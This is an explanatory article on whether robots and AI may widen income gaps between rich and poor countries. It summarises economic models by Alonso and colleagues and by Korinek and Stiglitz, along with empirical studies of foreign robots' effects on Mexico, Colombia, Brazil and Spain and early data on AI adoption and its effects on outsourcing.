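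In other ways the American position was stronger in 1945 than it is now. The country made most of its own industrial equipment then, whereas its AI companies depend on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. Its rivals in 1945 had to rebuild bombed factories, while today's rivals can download a model that is a few months behind the best. China is also already ahead in robots.

American governments also chose to help their rivals rebuild, partly because they wanted prosperous allies and customers. A government that tried to use AI to outgrow the rest of the world would have to hold its rivals back for years and stop its own companies from making some of their most profitable sales.

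## How could automation widen the gap between rich and poor countries?

Automation could widen the gap because machines that replace workers save the most money where wages are high. It could also draw investment away from poor countries and lower the price of what they export. The effect depends heavily on which workers AI replaces. If it mainly replaces people with degrees, poor countries could gain a great deal, because they have always been short of graduates.

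### Two countries with the same robots

A poor country can fall behind even if it has access to the same technology as a rich one. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an IMF working paper, shows this with a model of two countries that can use the same robots, defined as any capital that does work people used to do, including software and AI. The countries differ only in their level of total factor productivity (TFP), for example because one has better institutions.

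output = A × capital^0.35 × (effective labour)^0.65

effective labour = [e^(1/σ) × workers^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) × (b × robots)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A is the country's TFP, b is the productivity of robots, and e is the weight on workers relative to robots. Ordinary capital, such as buildings and trucks, makes both workers and robots more productive. σ is the elasticity of substitution between workers and robots, and a value of 1 gives the fixed income shares of the Cobb-Douglas formula.

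Alonso and colleagues chose values that make the rich country's GDP per head 15 times the poor country's, which is the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. In their model, income from robots is 4% of the rich country's total, capital and robots wear out at 5% a year, and investors want a return of about 4% after covering that wear. These values imply that the poor country's total factor productivity (TFP) is about a fifth of the rich country's. The income gap is much larger than the TFP gap because a more productive country also attracts more capital.

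### Better robots help high-wage countries most

Firms buy robots to save on wages, so the rich country starts with many more of them:

robots per worker, rich ÷ poor = (wage, rich ÷ poor)^σ

If wages are 14 times as high in the rich country as in the poor one, the rich country has 14 times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, about 200 times as many when σ is 2, and about 2,700 times as many when σ is 3. When robots improve, a country that has hardly any of them gains almost nothing.

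The table shows what happens in the long run if robots become twice as productive in both countries. Alonso and colleagues report the 39% rise in the rich country's GDP, and the other figures follow from their equations.

| σ | Rich country's GDP | Rich country's wages | Poor country's GDP | Poor country's wages | Income gap (was 15 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.7% | +4.7% | +4.7% | +4.7% | 15 to 1 |
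| 2 | +15% | +7% | +0.9% | +0.5% | 17 to 1 |
| 3 | +39% | +12% | +0.15% | +0.05% | 21 to 1 |

When σ is 3, robots' share of the rich country's income rises from 4% to 16%, and workers there receive less than a fifth of the extra income. In the poor country, robots' share of income starts at only about 0.02%.

The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well. Across 43 countries in 2010, factories in countries with 10% higher wages had about 17% more robots per worker, which would suggest a σ of about 1.65. Alonso and colleagues consider values from 1.5 to 3 plausible. But high-wage countries also have more engineers and steadier electricity, so wages may not be the main reason they have more robots.

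Other estimates of the divergence are less extreme. The American gain of up to 19.5% mentioned earlier comes from the later journal version of the paper (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones, a far smaller gap than that between 39% and 0.15%.

Automation can also widen the gap between countries while hurting unskilled workers most in the rich one. When Alonso and colleagues let robots replace only unskilled workers, GDP rises by about 23% in the rich country and very little in the poor one. Their equations imply that unskilled pay falls by about 5% in the rich country and hardly changes in the poor one, while skilled pay rises in step with GDP in both.

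### A gap or a delay?

If robots kept improving, the poor country would start to use them too and follow the same path as the rich country, but later. The gap looks permanent when the analysis includes only a single improvement. When σ is 3, robots' productivity would have to double nearly four times before their share of income in the poor country matched their initial share in the rich country.

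Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, turns this into a rule for how long a poor country has to wait:

delay = time it takes machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

In its example, a robot costs $50,000 a year. Replacing a $65,000 worker in Seattle with the robot saves an employer $15,000, but replacing a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, would lose $48,000. Because the Seattle worker costs about 32 times as much, the cost of robots must halve about five times after they become worth buying in Seattle before they are worth buying in Lilongwe. If the cost halves every three years, that takes about 15 years.

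The wait could be much shorter for software. Epoch AI estimates that AI prices fall 13-fold a year, which means they halve about every three months. At that rate, the same disadvantage would delay adoption by only about 16 months. This is a minimum, since firms also need reliable electricity, internet connections and managers who can reorganise the work.

A country that lags by a fixed number of years is further behind in income when growth is faster. If two countries both grow by 2% a year, the one that is ten years ahead is 22% richer. If they both grow by 18% a year, it is more than five times richer. Coefficient Giving's main scenario has a ten-year delay and growth that climbs to 18% a year over 15 years. After 25 years, average income in the developing world outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, though still far above today's level.

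That scenario assumes that robots will be able to do most physical work. By the essay's own account, its argument matters much less if AI automates only office work, because poor countries could then specialise in making goods by hand. The assumption that every country eventually completes the same path may also be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. Those that did catch up used low wages to win export industries, then spent the earnings on machines. Automation could close that route by taking over the low-wage work first.

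### Savings that go abroad

Better robots raise the return on capital in both countries, but more in the rich one, so savers in the poor country invest abroad instead of at home. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, when σ is 3, this temporarily lowers the poor country's GDP. Wages fall at first in both countries, but fall further in the poor one and take longer to recover there.

Suppose a poor country produces $1,000 a year per head with $3,800 of capital, which returns about 4% after wear and tear. Its residents move a tenth of that capital into foreign robots that return 6%. With less equipment at home, GDP falls to $964 and wages fall from $650 to $626. But capital owners' income, after wear and tear, rises from $160 to $189. As a group, residents are slightly richer, even though the country produces less.

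In the long run, these foreign investments provide nearly all of the poor country's gain from better robots. Its residents consume more than the country produces and pay for the difference with income from abroad. Banning investment abroad would prevent most of the fall in GDP, but residents would lose nearly all of the later gain.

The model treats each country as a single household that owns everything, so it cannot show how residents would divide the gain. In practice, few people in the poorest countries own foreign shares. A worker whose wage fell from $650 to $626 would not benefit from a wealthy neighbour's investment in American robots. A government could spread the gain by investing on everyone's behalf, but it would first need the money to invest.

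The effect would be similar for the many poor countries that borrow from abroad instead of lending, because a foreign company that might have built a factory in Ethiopia could earn more by building an automated one at home.

### A lower price for what poor countries sell

The losses described so far are temporary, but a fall in export prices could make a poor country permanently poorer. Alonso and colleagues show this by adding a second good to their model. We can think of the two goods as software and clothing. Skilled workers receive 35% of the income from making software and 25% from making clothing. In the rich country, 30% of workers have more than a secondary education, compared with 2% in the poor one, so the poor country makes only clothing.

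Robots that replace unskilled workers make clothing cheaper relative to software. The rich country, which has plenty of robots, begins to make more clothing despite the lower price. The poor country has so few robots that its productivity barely rises, but it also has to sell at the lower price. If it produces 0.1% more clothing and the price falls by 5%, its income falls by about 5%. The low price also discourages investment. If robots replace workers easily enough, the poor country's GDP ends up lower than before.

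Korinek and Stiglitz consider a crowded country with little farmland that exports textiles to buy food. If its workers already live close to subsistence and the price of textiles falls, some can no longer afford enough to eat. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that such a country could return to the conditions Thomas Malthus described in 1798, in which population growth absorbed every gain in output and most people stayed at subsistence.

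Inventors respond to wages in rich countries, so they may develop machines that do great harm to poor ones. The economist Lant Pritchett argues that wages in rich countries are high partly because those countries restrict immigration. Once a company has developed a machine that saves on American wages, it can often sell that machine around the world at little extra cost. A garment worker in Bangladesh may then have to compete with a machine that nobody would have invented to save on Bangladeshi wages.

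### Countries that sell natural resources

AI could also hurt countries that export oil or minerals, by helping their customers to use less. Korinek and Stiglitz model a world in which rich countries combine skilled labour with imported resources:

world output = skilled labour^γ × resources^(1−γ)

Resource exporters receive a share of 1 − γ. Better software for running power grids or planning deliveries raises γ by letting firms use more skilled work and less fuel.

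If the exporters' share of world output fell from 20% to 15% while total output rose from 100 to 110, their income would fall from 20 to 16.5, a loss of 17.5%. Everyone else's income would rise from 80 to 93.5. At a 15% share, the exporters would break even only if world output rose by a third.

In this model, the rise in output depends on how scarce the resource was. The table gives scarcity in units chosen so that the old and new methods are equally productive when the world has one unit of skilled labour per unit of the resource.

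| Skilled labour per unit of the resource | World output | Exporters' income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | −25% |
| 6.7 | +10% | −17.5% |
| 315 | +33% | No change |
| 1,000 | +41% | +6% |

The exporters therefore gain only if the shortage was so severe that easing it transforms the world economy.

It is less clear that AI will reduce demand for resources. Korinek and Stiglitz think it probably will, but they acknowledge that data centres use a lot of energy. Coefficient Giving expects demand to grow for the minerals used in the new machines. In another version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model, which adds ordinary capital, machines that replace workers raise the income of resource owners, because output grows and still needs resources. The same automation could make an oil exporter poorer and a copper exporter richer.

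### Why nobody compensates the losers

In the example, the rest of the world gains 13.5 and the resource exporters lose 3.5. The rest of the world could cover the whole loss and still be 10 better off. Inside one country, a government could tax the winners and pay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no world government can do this between countries, and that national governments care mainly about their own citizens. The exporting countries cannot tax the people who gained, because those people live abroad.

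Two partial remedies have been proposed. Poor countries could be allowed to use new technology without paying for patents, which would cost inventors little because they earn most of their profits in rich countries. International tax rules could also let each government tax technology companies on the business they do in its country. Both changes need the agreement of the countries that would pay for them.

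In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz thought that China might be one of the winners from automation. In their model, a country gains from labour-saving machines if it has enough capital, including the skills of its workers, relative to its supply of unskilled labour. China had already moved well beyond exports that relied on cheap labour. Its working-age population is also shrinking, so some of the workers whom machines replace can retire. China's large share of new robot installations since 2021 is consistent with the forecast. By contrast, many African countries have little capital and a fast-growing number of young people who will need jobs.

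### If AI replaces office workers first

These arguments about export prices all assume that machines replace unskilled workers, though today's AI is much better at office work than at sewing or harvesting. Alonso and colleagues note that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price effect would reverse and make the poor country's exports more valuable.

*What will AI do to global inequality?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the Heckscher–Ohlin model of trade to this case. In the model, countries export goods that use the resources they have in abundance. Trade makes workers with the same skills earn the same everywhere, so rich countries are richer only because more of their people are skilled. If AI does skilled work, that work becomes cheap and unskilled work becomes relatively scarce, which brings average wages in rich and poor countries closer together.

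Profits from AI can undo this. Suppose 60% of workers in the rich countries are skilled, compared with 10% in the poor countries, which have 80% of the world's people. Skilled workers earn $50,000 and unskilled workers $10,000. AI then cuts skilled pay to $20,000 and raises unskilled pay to $15,000. It also produces profits averaging $10,000 per person worldwide, but 80% of these profits go to residents of the rich countries.

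| Average per person | Rich countries | Poor countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages before AI | $34,000 | $14,000 | 2.4 |
| Wages after AI | $18,000 | $15,500 | 1.2 |
| Wages and AI profits | $58,000 | $18,000 | 3.2 |

The poor countries are better off than before but further behind the rich ones. In the post's model, they would have to own about two-thirds of the profits to stop the gap from growing, and they own only a few per cent of the world's AI capital. Hosting a foreign company's data centre would not help much, because the host would mostly earn rent and electricity payments that do not rise with the value of AI.

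The argument is weakest on the size of these profits. Competition that would limit what a leading country earns from AI would also help poor countries catch up, because their firms and governments could buy skilled work cheaply. But the wage effect is probably weaker than in the model, because skills explain only about half of the income differences between countries.

Some poor countries also export office work. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* reports that people who work remotely for foreign companies earn two to four times as much as factory workers in their own countries. Many governments hoped their economies could move straight from farming to this kind of work. AI that could do a remote worker's whole job would probably cost less than the worker, so the countries that had moved furthest into remote work could lose the most.

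*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2025) finds that AI's effect on advanced and emerging economies depends on which problems it can solve. In the paper's model, routine workers pass the problems they cannot solve to experts. Before AI, the emerging economy exports routine work, such as answering customers' calls, and the advanced economy exports expertise. *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (IESE Business School, 2026) explains the two possible results. If AI can solve only the problems a routine worker can, it takes over routine tasks, and the most knowledgeable people in the emerging economy move into expert work, which their country might begin to export. If AI can solve the problems an expert can, the advanced economy can supply much more expertise and needs more routine workers abroad to use it.

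The second result is hard to apply to advanced AI, which could also do the routine work. It would hold only while computing power was too scarce to spend on answering calls. Ide and Talamas find that if only the emerging economy bans autonomous AI, its less skilled workers gain little and its most knowledgeable people lose. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), an earlier paper by the same economists, notes that a single AI system could push people into expert work in an advanced economy and out of it in a developing one, because an AI that counts as basic in the first may know more than most experts in the second.

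### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

A country with few doctors, teachers or engineers could gain more from AI than a country with plenty. Suppose a clinic's nurses can treat 200 patients a day, but each patient first needs a diagnosis and the only doctor can make 30 a day, so the clinic treats 30 people. If AI makes reliable diagnoses, the clinic can treat 200. A hospital with ten doctors and as many nurses as the clinic can already diagnose 300 people a day, which is more than its nurses can treat, so the AI does not help it treat more.

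AI can help a clinic treat more patients only until something else runs short. If a clinic treats 30 patients a day and has enough medicine for 40, AI can raise the number to 40 at most. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* argues that the effect of AI on a poor country depends on what is holding that country back. AI can make up for a lack of knowledge much more easily than a lack of roads, medicines or honest officials.

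Lack of knowledge holds back a good deal of production. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a Nigerian firm that struggles to run a chemical plant because it cannot find chemical engineers. Korinek and Stiglitz see large possible gains in farming, where AI could advise each farmer on crops, soil and weather. Digital marketplaces could also help small farmers sell at fair prices, without middlemen who take much of the value. Farming employs so many people in the poorest countries that even basic advice could reach more of them than a new export industry would.

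The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* adds that AI tutors could train engineers for industries such as chipmaking, and that live translation could let people sell services to customers whose language they do not speak. None of this requires a country to develop its own AI or make chips. A clinic can use a model that an American or Chinese company spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and pay only for the answers it needs.

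AI needs electricity and an internet connection. The Center for Global Development reports that fewer than half of people in low-income countries had electricity, and only 20% had used the internet in the previous three months, compared with 90% in high-income countries. Nurses and agricultural advisers could pass on what they learn from AI to people who are not online, so these figures understate how many people it could help. Poor access is a more serious obstacle for firms, which would need power and connections all day.

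For now, people who were already doing well benefit most from AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) finds that a small group of professionals generates almost all the value of AI use in developing economies. *AI and the global productivity divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) expects poorer countries to benefit from their young workforces and from knowledge that spreads from abroad, but warns that structural weaknesses could outweigh both advantages. The theoretical case for catching up is therefore strongest for middle-income countries such as India or Vietnam, which have electricity, schools and working firms but too few experts. It is weakest for the poorest countries, which lack experts and most of what experts need to work.

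## Have robots and AI taken growth away from poorer countries so far?

Some workers in poorer countries have probably lost their factory jobs because of robots in rich countries, but the measured losses are small compared with the size of those poorer countries' economies. It is too early to say whether the same is true of AI, because most figures on AI and poorer countries describe which jobs it could affect or how ready a country is to use it, and very few measure changes in income.

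### Why factories mattered so much

A few non-Western countries, such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, caught up with the West by industrialising. South Korea built up textiles in the 1960s, heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s, according to AI Frontiers. Low wages helped it get started. If a garment worker earns $3 a day in a poor country and $150 in America, the labour in each shirt costs a fifth as much in the poor country, even if the worker there makes only a tenth as many shirts. Profits from one industry paid for the machines in the next, and workers who changed jobs took their skills with them.

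Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, explains why manufacturing suits poor countries. Factories can employ many people with little schooling, who produce much more there than on a farm. Productivity in formal factories also tends to catch up with that of rich countries, whatever the country's other weaknesses. Poor countries can also export software or financial services, but those industries need graduates. Most other services sell only to local customers, who have little to spend.

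The advantage may not extend to small workshops. Liu (2024), in *Generative AI*, finds that output per worker in manufacturing as a whole grew by only 0.7% a year between 1950 and 2010 in low- and lower-middle-income countries, more slowly than in farming.

Machines abroad have closed this route to growth before. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) cites Robert Allen's work on the first Industrial Revolution, when mechanised Western mills destroyed textile jobs from India to Morocco. Low wages there no longer made up for the lower productivity of working by hand.

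### Factory jobs now peak earlier

As a country gets richer, manufacturing's share of jobs usually rises at first. It later falls because machines replace factory workers and people spend more on services. Rodrik used data on 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012 to estimate the income at which the share peaks, measured in 1990 dollars and adjusted for price differences between countries.

| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
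|---|---|---|
| Highest share of jobs in manufacturing | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per head at that point | $12,088 | $4,447 |
| Highest share of output from manufacturing | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income per head at that point | $49,021 | $22,026 |

Since 1990, countries have begun to lose factory jobs at much lower incomes than before, little more than a third of the earlier level. Economists call this premature deindustrialisation. Rodrik acknowledges that 1990 is a somewhat arbitrary dividing line, but estimates that don't use that line also show manufacturing's share of jobs falling steadily from decade to decade.

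The lower peak in factory employment matters less than the lower income at which it occurs. Suppose a factory worker produces $4,000 a year and everyone else produces $1,000. A country with 18.9% of its workers in factories then produces about 5% less than one with 21.5%. The larger loss comes later, because people who leave farming find work in street trading or domestic service, where productivity grows slowly, instead of in factories.

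Competition from Asian exporters explains the regional differences in manufacturing's share of jobs better than robots in rich countries do. For a given income and population, that share was 13 percentage points lower in Latin America after 2000 than in the 1950s, and almost 10 points lower in rich countries. In Asia, it hardly changed, and manufacturing's share of output rose. If robots in rich countries had been the main cause, Asian exporters should have been among the worst affected. Competition from those exporters hit countries that had built up their factories behind tariffs and then opened to trade.

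Rodrik's model shows how progress abroad can also shrink a poor country's industry. In a country too small to affect world prices:

change in manufacturing's share of jobs = c × (change in the world price of manufactured goods + factory productivity growth − productivity growth elsewhere)

Here c is a positive constant, and the price of manufactured goods is measured relative to other prices. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in the country's factories and by 1% in the rest of its economy. If the relative world price of manufactured goods falls by 1% a year, the bracket is +1% and factories gain workers. If the price falls by 3% a year, the bracket is −1% and factories lose workers, even though their productivity is growing faster than the rest of the economy's.

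Robots in rich countries can push down the world price of manufactured goods, so a country without robots may face lower prices without becoming more productive. But about half of the decline that Rodrik finds in manufacturing's share of jobs had already happened by the 1980s, before industrial robots were common. Robots can therefore explain only part of premature deindustrialisation, and estimating how much requires studies of robots themselves.

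### American robots and Mexican workers

Mexico is a good place to look for harm from foreign robots, because its exports to the United States were worth about 30% of its GDP in 2015. Many of its factories, called *maquiladoras*, assemble American parts into finished goods that they send back to the United States. These factories' share of Mexican manufacturing jobs rose from 4% in 1980 to 28% in 2002.

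*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) compares Mexican areas that were more and less exposed to American robots between 1990 and 2015. An area's exposure depends on what its export workers made in 1990 and how many robots American firms later installed in the same industries. Suppose American carmakers add 20 competing robots for every 1,000 Mexicans who make cars and parts for export. An area where 10% of workers have such jobs faces two robots per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.2 in an area where 1% do.

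American firms might also have bought robots because of events in Mexico, such as rising wages. To separate cause from effect, Faber used robot purchases in other countries to predict American ones. European carmakers, for example, are unlikely to have bought robots because wages rose in Mexico.

Between 1990 and 2015, the share of people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less in an area with average exposure than it would have with none. Across Mexico, that amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs, or roughly half a per cent of all employment. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of exporting factories fell by similar proportions, which suggests that trade caused the losses.

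Faber's results don't show whether production moved back to the United States or never went to Mexico, but the effect on Mexican workers is much the same. American firms had good reason to put the robots at home. Installing a robot and fitting it into a production line adds 40–150% to its price, and the specialists who do this work are easier to find in the United States.

Artuc and colleagues studied the same two countries from 2004 to 2014, using Mexican tax records of each area's exports. They found that one more American robot per 1,000 workers reduced the growth of an area's exports to the United States per worker by 6.7%. The actual increase in robots was about half that, which implies a reduction of roughly 3%. The result holds when they allow for competition from China.

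However, they found no overall effect on the number of people in paid employment. Manufacturing jobs fell in areas where many workers did tasks that robots could do, and rose elsewhere. Brookings' *Are robots in Michigan destroying jobs in Chihuahua*, a short account of the research, calls even the local job losses negligible.

The two studies reach similar conclusions about exports but different ones about jobs. Faber covers 25 years and measures each area's industries in 1990, before robots could have influenced them. Artuc and colleagues start in 2004, so they miss any earlier losses, but they use records of what each area exported, which Faber had to infer. Like the studies of American areas exposed to Chinese imports, both leave out benefits that reach the whole country, such as cheaper American parts. The figure of 270,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the harm to exposed areas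 but a poor guide to how robots affected Mexico's national income.

Artuc and colleagues also studied robots inside Mexico and did find a fall in paid employment there. The displaced workers mostly moved into informal work, such as day labour or self-employment, rather than unemployment. Total employment figures can therefore leave out much of the damage in poorer countries, where people who lose a factory job often cannot afford to be without work.

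### Colombia and Brazil

Colombia had only 124 robots in 2016, so it shows the effects of foreign robots more clearly. In *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020) combined Colombian social security records with data on American robots from 2011 to 2016. Employment and earnings fell in the Colombian industries whose American counterparts had installed many robots. Firms in those industries dismissed more people and hired fewer.

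*Robots Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025) tracks individual workers and finds that those in industries highly exposed to robots earned less in total between 2009 and 2016. Those who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided the loss, while those who had to change industry or move to another area lost the most.

The same analysis finds that Colombia's exports to the United States fell mainly in the primary sector, which includes farming and mining. This fits poorly with the idea that American robots took over the work of Colombian factories. American factories may have used fewer raw materials or bought them elsewhere, but the reason is not yet established, so the link between robots and pay is less certain for Colombia than for Mexico.

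Faber cites work by Stemmler, who found that foreign robots also reduced manufacturing employment in Brazil by reducing exports of finished goods. Ripani, in the Inter-American Development Bank study *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean*, reports lower employment and pay in Colombia and Brazil. But the study reports that employment rose in Mexico, where Faber found that it fell. Mexican factories are closely tied to American ones, so they may gain orders when their American customers become more productive.

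### Spanish firms that bought more abroad

Using robots led Spanish manufacturers to import more from lower-income countries and to own more businesses there. *Automation, trade and multinational activity* (Stapleton and Webb, 2020) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. It used robot patents to find out when particular tasks could be automated, and compared firms that relied on those tasks with firms that did not.

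For example, a Spanish firm might make 100,000 car seats a year and spend €20 per seat on parts from Morocco, or €2 million in all. If robots then took over some of the Moroccan work, the firm would spend €16 per seat on Moroccan parts, and the seats would also be cheaper to produce.

| Seats sold after automation | Spending on Moroccan parts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | €1.60 million | −20% |
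| 110,000 | €1.76 million | −12% |
| 125,000 | €2.00 million | None |
| 150,000 | €2.40 million | +20% |

Morocco gains if the firm's sales grow by more than a quarter, and loses otherwise.

The example also shows that studies of individual firms can miss changes in what rivals buy. If the firm's 50,000 extra seat sales come from a rival without robots, that rival buys €1 million less in Moroccan parts. Morocco then loses €600,000 overall, even though the firm with robots buys more from it. This problem could be serious in Spain, because Stapleton and Webb note in *Why automation in Spanish firms did not cause reshoring* that only a small subset of firms automated.

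### Why the results differ

The Latin American studies mostly find losses because they measure what happened to suppliers, including those whose customers bought less or closed. The Spanish study measures buyers that adopted robots, and those buyers were likely to grow, so both results can be true.

The United States may also be unusual. Faber cites a study across many countries in which rich countries with more robots imported more from developing ones, but American robots had no such effect. American firms had already sent a lot of simple assembly work to Mexico, so they had more to bring back than firms in countries that had sent little work abroad. Those countries also had more reason to look for foreign suppliers as they grew.

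Few firms have brought work home. Artuc and colleagues cite a survey in which about 4% of firms in several European countries moved some production back between 2010 and 2012, while many more continued to move production abroad. They also cite research that found no link between robots and the growth of foreign purchasing over the whole period from 2000 to 2014. After 2010, however, foreign purchasing grew more slowly where robots spread fastest. The harm to poorer countries could therefore increase as robots improve, and the older results may understate it.

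None of these studies estimates how much income per head a poorer country has lost. The Alonso model predicts that better robots would draw investment towards rich countries, but a comparison of areas within Mexico could not detect a fall in investment that affected the whole country.

### What the first growth figures for AI measure

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, affects office work more than factory work. The most detailed early comparison of its effects on growth comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, studied 16 industries in 56 economies, 29 of them advanced, and asked which industries grew fastest between 2022 and 2023:

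growth of an industry = β × AI exposure × AI preparedness + other factors

AI exposure measures how much of an industry's work generative AI could help with, based on American jobs. It is highest in finance, education and information services, and lowest in farming, transport and construction. AI preparedness is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) score from 0 to 1 that combines digital networks, skills, innovation and law. The median score is 0.71 among the advanced economies and 0.54 among the emerging ones. Scores for the emerging economies range from 0.35 in Nepal to 0.80 in Singapore.

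The study estimates that β is about 3. This means that when a country's preparedness is one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between countries), growth is about 2 percentage points higher in a highly exposed industry than in one with little exposure. If this effect comes from AI, a bank gains more from AI in Denmark than in Nepal, while a farm gains little in either country.

Gambacorta and colleagues then calculated what would happen if every country's preparedness rose by the same amount. Growth would rise by 0.6 points more in the average advanced economy than in Cambodia, the country that would gain least, and by 0.4 points more in the average emerging economy than in Cambodia. These figures are hypothetical and relative to Cambodia, so they don't measure how much growth AI has already added.

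The calculation applies the same rise in preparedness to every country, so the gap of 0.2 points between the two groups comes entirely from their mix of industries. Luxembourg and Hong Kong gain the most because they have large financial sectors. Norway is rich and well prepared but gains relatively little because of its large mining sector, which includes oil.

The link to AI itself is also weak. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so 2023 was very early for AI to affect the growth of whole industries. Finance and information services may have grown faster in well-prepared countries for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or a stronger recovery from the pandemic. A single year of data cannot show whether these industries were already growing faster before generative AI existed.

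In a later BIS paper, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) simulate a longer period. They estimate that if AI added 0.5% a year to American total factor productivity (TFP) for a decade, GDP would rise by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If other countries closed half of their gap in preparedness with the United States, the difference would be less than 1 point. At the higher figure, an income gap of 10 to 1 would widen to about 10.2 to 1, a far smaller change than those of the nineteenth century. But the simulation covers AI that raises productivity modestly, not advanced AI.

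### Exposure, use and income

Exposure scores, which estimate which jobs AI could affect, exist for most countries. Data on how many people or firms use AI are patchy, and there are hardly any measurements of its effect on national income. The table shows recent figures from the World Bank. The first two rows come from its annual *World Development Report*, published in August 2026, as reported by Roy in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*. The last row comes from the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026.

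| | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that generative AI could automate | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Jobs that it could make more productive | Over 18% | Over 16% |
| Firms that use AI | 43% (United States) | 23% (India, formal firms only) |

By the first two measures, poorer countries look better placed than rich ones. For every job AI could automate in poorer countries, it could make more than three others more productive, compared with just over one in rich countries.

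But exposure to AI can bring both gains and losses. When AI takes over a clerk's work, the employer saves money and the clerk may lose a job. The BIS treats exposed industries as the ones that will grow, while the World Bank counts jobs open to automation as a risk. Countries with few exposed jobs therefore have less to gain or lose from AI.

Actual use probably matters more than exposure. Suppose AI makes a worker 20% more productive in every job it can improve, but only in firms that use it. If firms of all kinds are equally likely to use AI, the gain in output is:

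share of jobs × 20% × share of firms that use AI

This gives about 1.5% in the United States and 0.7% in India. The two countries would gain nearly the same if all firms used AI, so almost all of the difference comes from the share of firms that use it. The true gap is probably wider, because most Indian workers are outside formal firms and the World Bank finds that India lags further behind in advanced uses.

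AI use also varies for reasons other than income. The United States has the most computing power and the best models, but a smaller share of its people use generative AI than in Singapore, as Stanford HAI's figures showed. A ranking should not mix surveys of people with surveys of firms, because a worker may use a chatbot every day at a firm that has never bought one.

In October 2026 the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that AI was increasingly shaping countries' economic fortunes. *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns* (Patel, 2026) reports that AI's benefits are concentrating in a small group of countries. This is clearest in spending on building AI. But the group includes some emerging economies as well as rich countries. The later BIS paper finds that the boom has raised exports of chips and computing equipment from several of them.

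Overall growth in poorer countries has not suddenly collapsed. The World Bank expects output to grow by 6.8% a year in South Asia in 2026–27 and by 4.3% in sub-Saharan Africa in 2026. Africa's growth comes partly from demand for its mineral exports. Both regions might have grown faster without AI. But AI cannot have caused the poorest countries to stop catching up with richer ones, because that happened in the mid-2010s, well before ChatGPT.

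### Call centres and software

AI is most likely to have already hurt poorer countries through their exports of office work. Workers in India and the Philippines answer calls, process claims and write software for foreign companies, and other countries have planned to follow them. Kenya, for example, wants a million outsourcing jobs within five years, according to AI Frontiers.

The 2026 BIS paper reports early evidence of negative effects on call centres and outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines, but gives no figure for job losses. In December 2025, AI Frontiers reported a forecast that India's outsourcing industry could lose perhaps half a million jobs over the following three years, which is less than 0.1% of India's workforce of roughly 600 million. The loss would matter more than its size suggests, because these jobs pay well by local standards and bring in foreign currency.

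Job numbers and export revenue don't necessarily rise and fall together. Suppose 100 agents at a call centre in Manila answer 100,000 calls a month, and the centre charges $2 per call. AI then takes over 60% of the calls. The remaining calls are harder, so each takes 50% longer and the centre charges $3 for it.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with twice as many customers |
|---|---|---|---|
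| Calls that people answer | 100,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Agents | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Export revenue per month | $200,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |

If its call centres keep the same customers, the Philippines loses 40% of both the jobs and the revenue. If cheaper service persuades enough foreign companies to outsource for the first time, the country gains jobs and revenue instead. A call centre could also keep its revenue up with fewer employees by selling the AI service alongside its agents' work.

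The World Bank reports that South Asian industries with high exposure to AI are attracting more international partnerships and becoming more closely involved in global production. This suggests that demand for the region's office work has not collapsed across the board, though the partnerships may create few jobs.

In software, AI can either increase or eliminate the cost advantage of cheap junior staff. The 2026 BIS paper cites experiments in which AI made junior developers 21–67% more productive and senior ones 7–26%. Suppose a program costs $20,000 from junior developers in India and $25,000 from senior ones in the United States. If AI makes the juniors 40% more productive and the seniors 15%, the costs fall to about $14,300 and $21,700, and India's price advantage grows from 20% to 34%. But if an American developer can get the same program from AI for $5,000, the Indian firm loses the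 order.

Liu expects AI to limit the number of good office jobs in poorer countries, much as trade and technology limited their factory jobs, and calls this "premature de-professionalization". In Liu's simulations, the share of workers in finance, software and professional services stops growing earlier and at a lower income than it did in rich countries. Countries that adopt AI late could be left exporting raw materials, with most people in farming or low-paid services.

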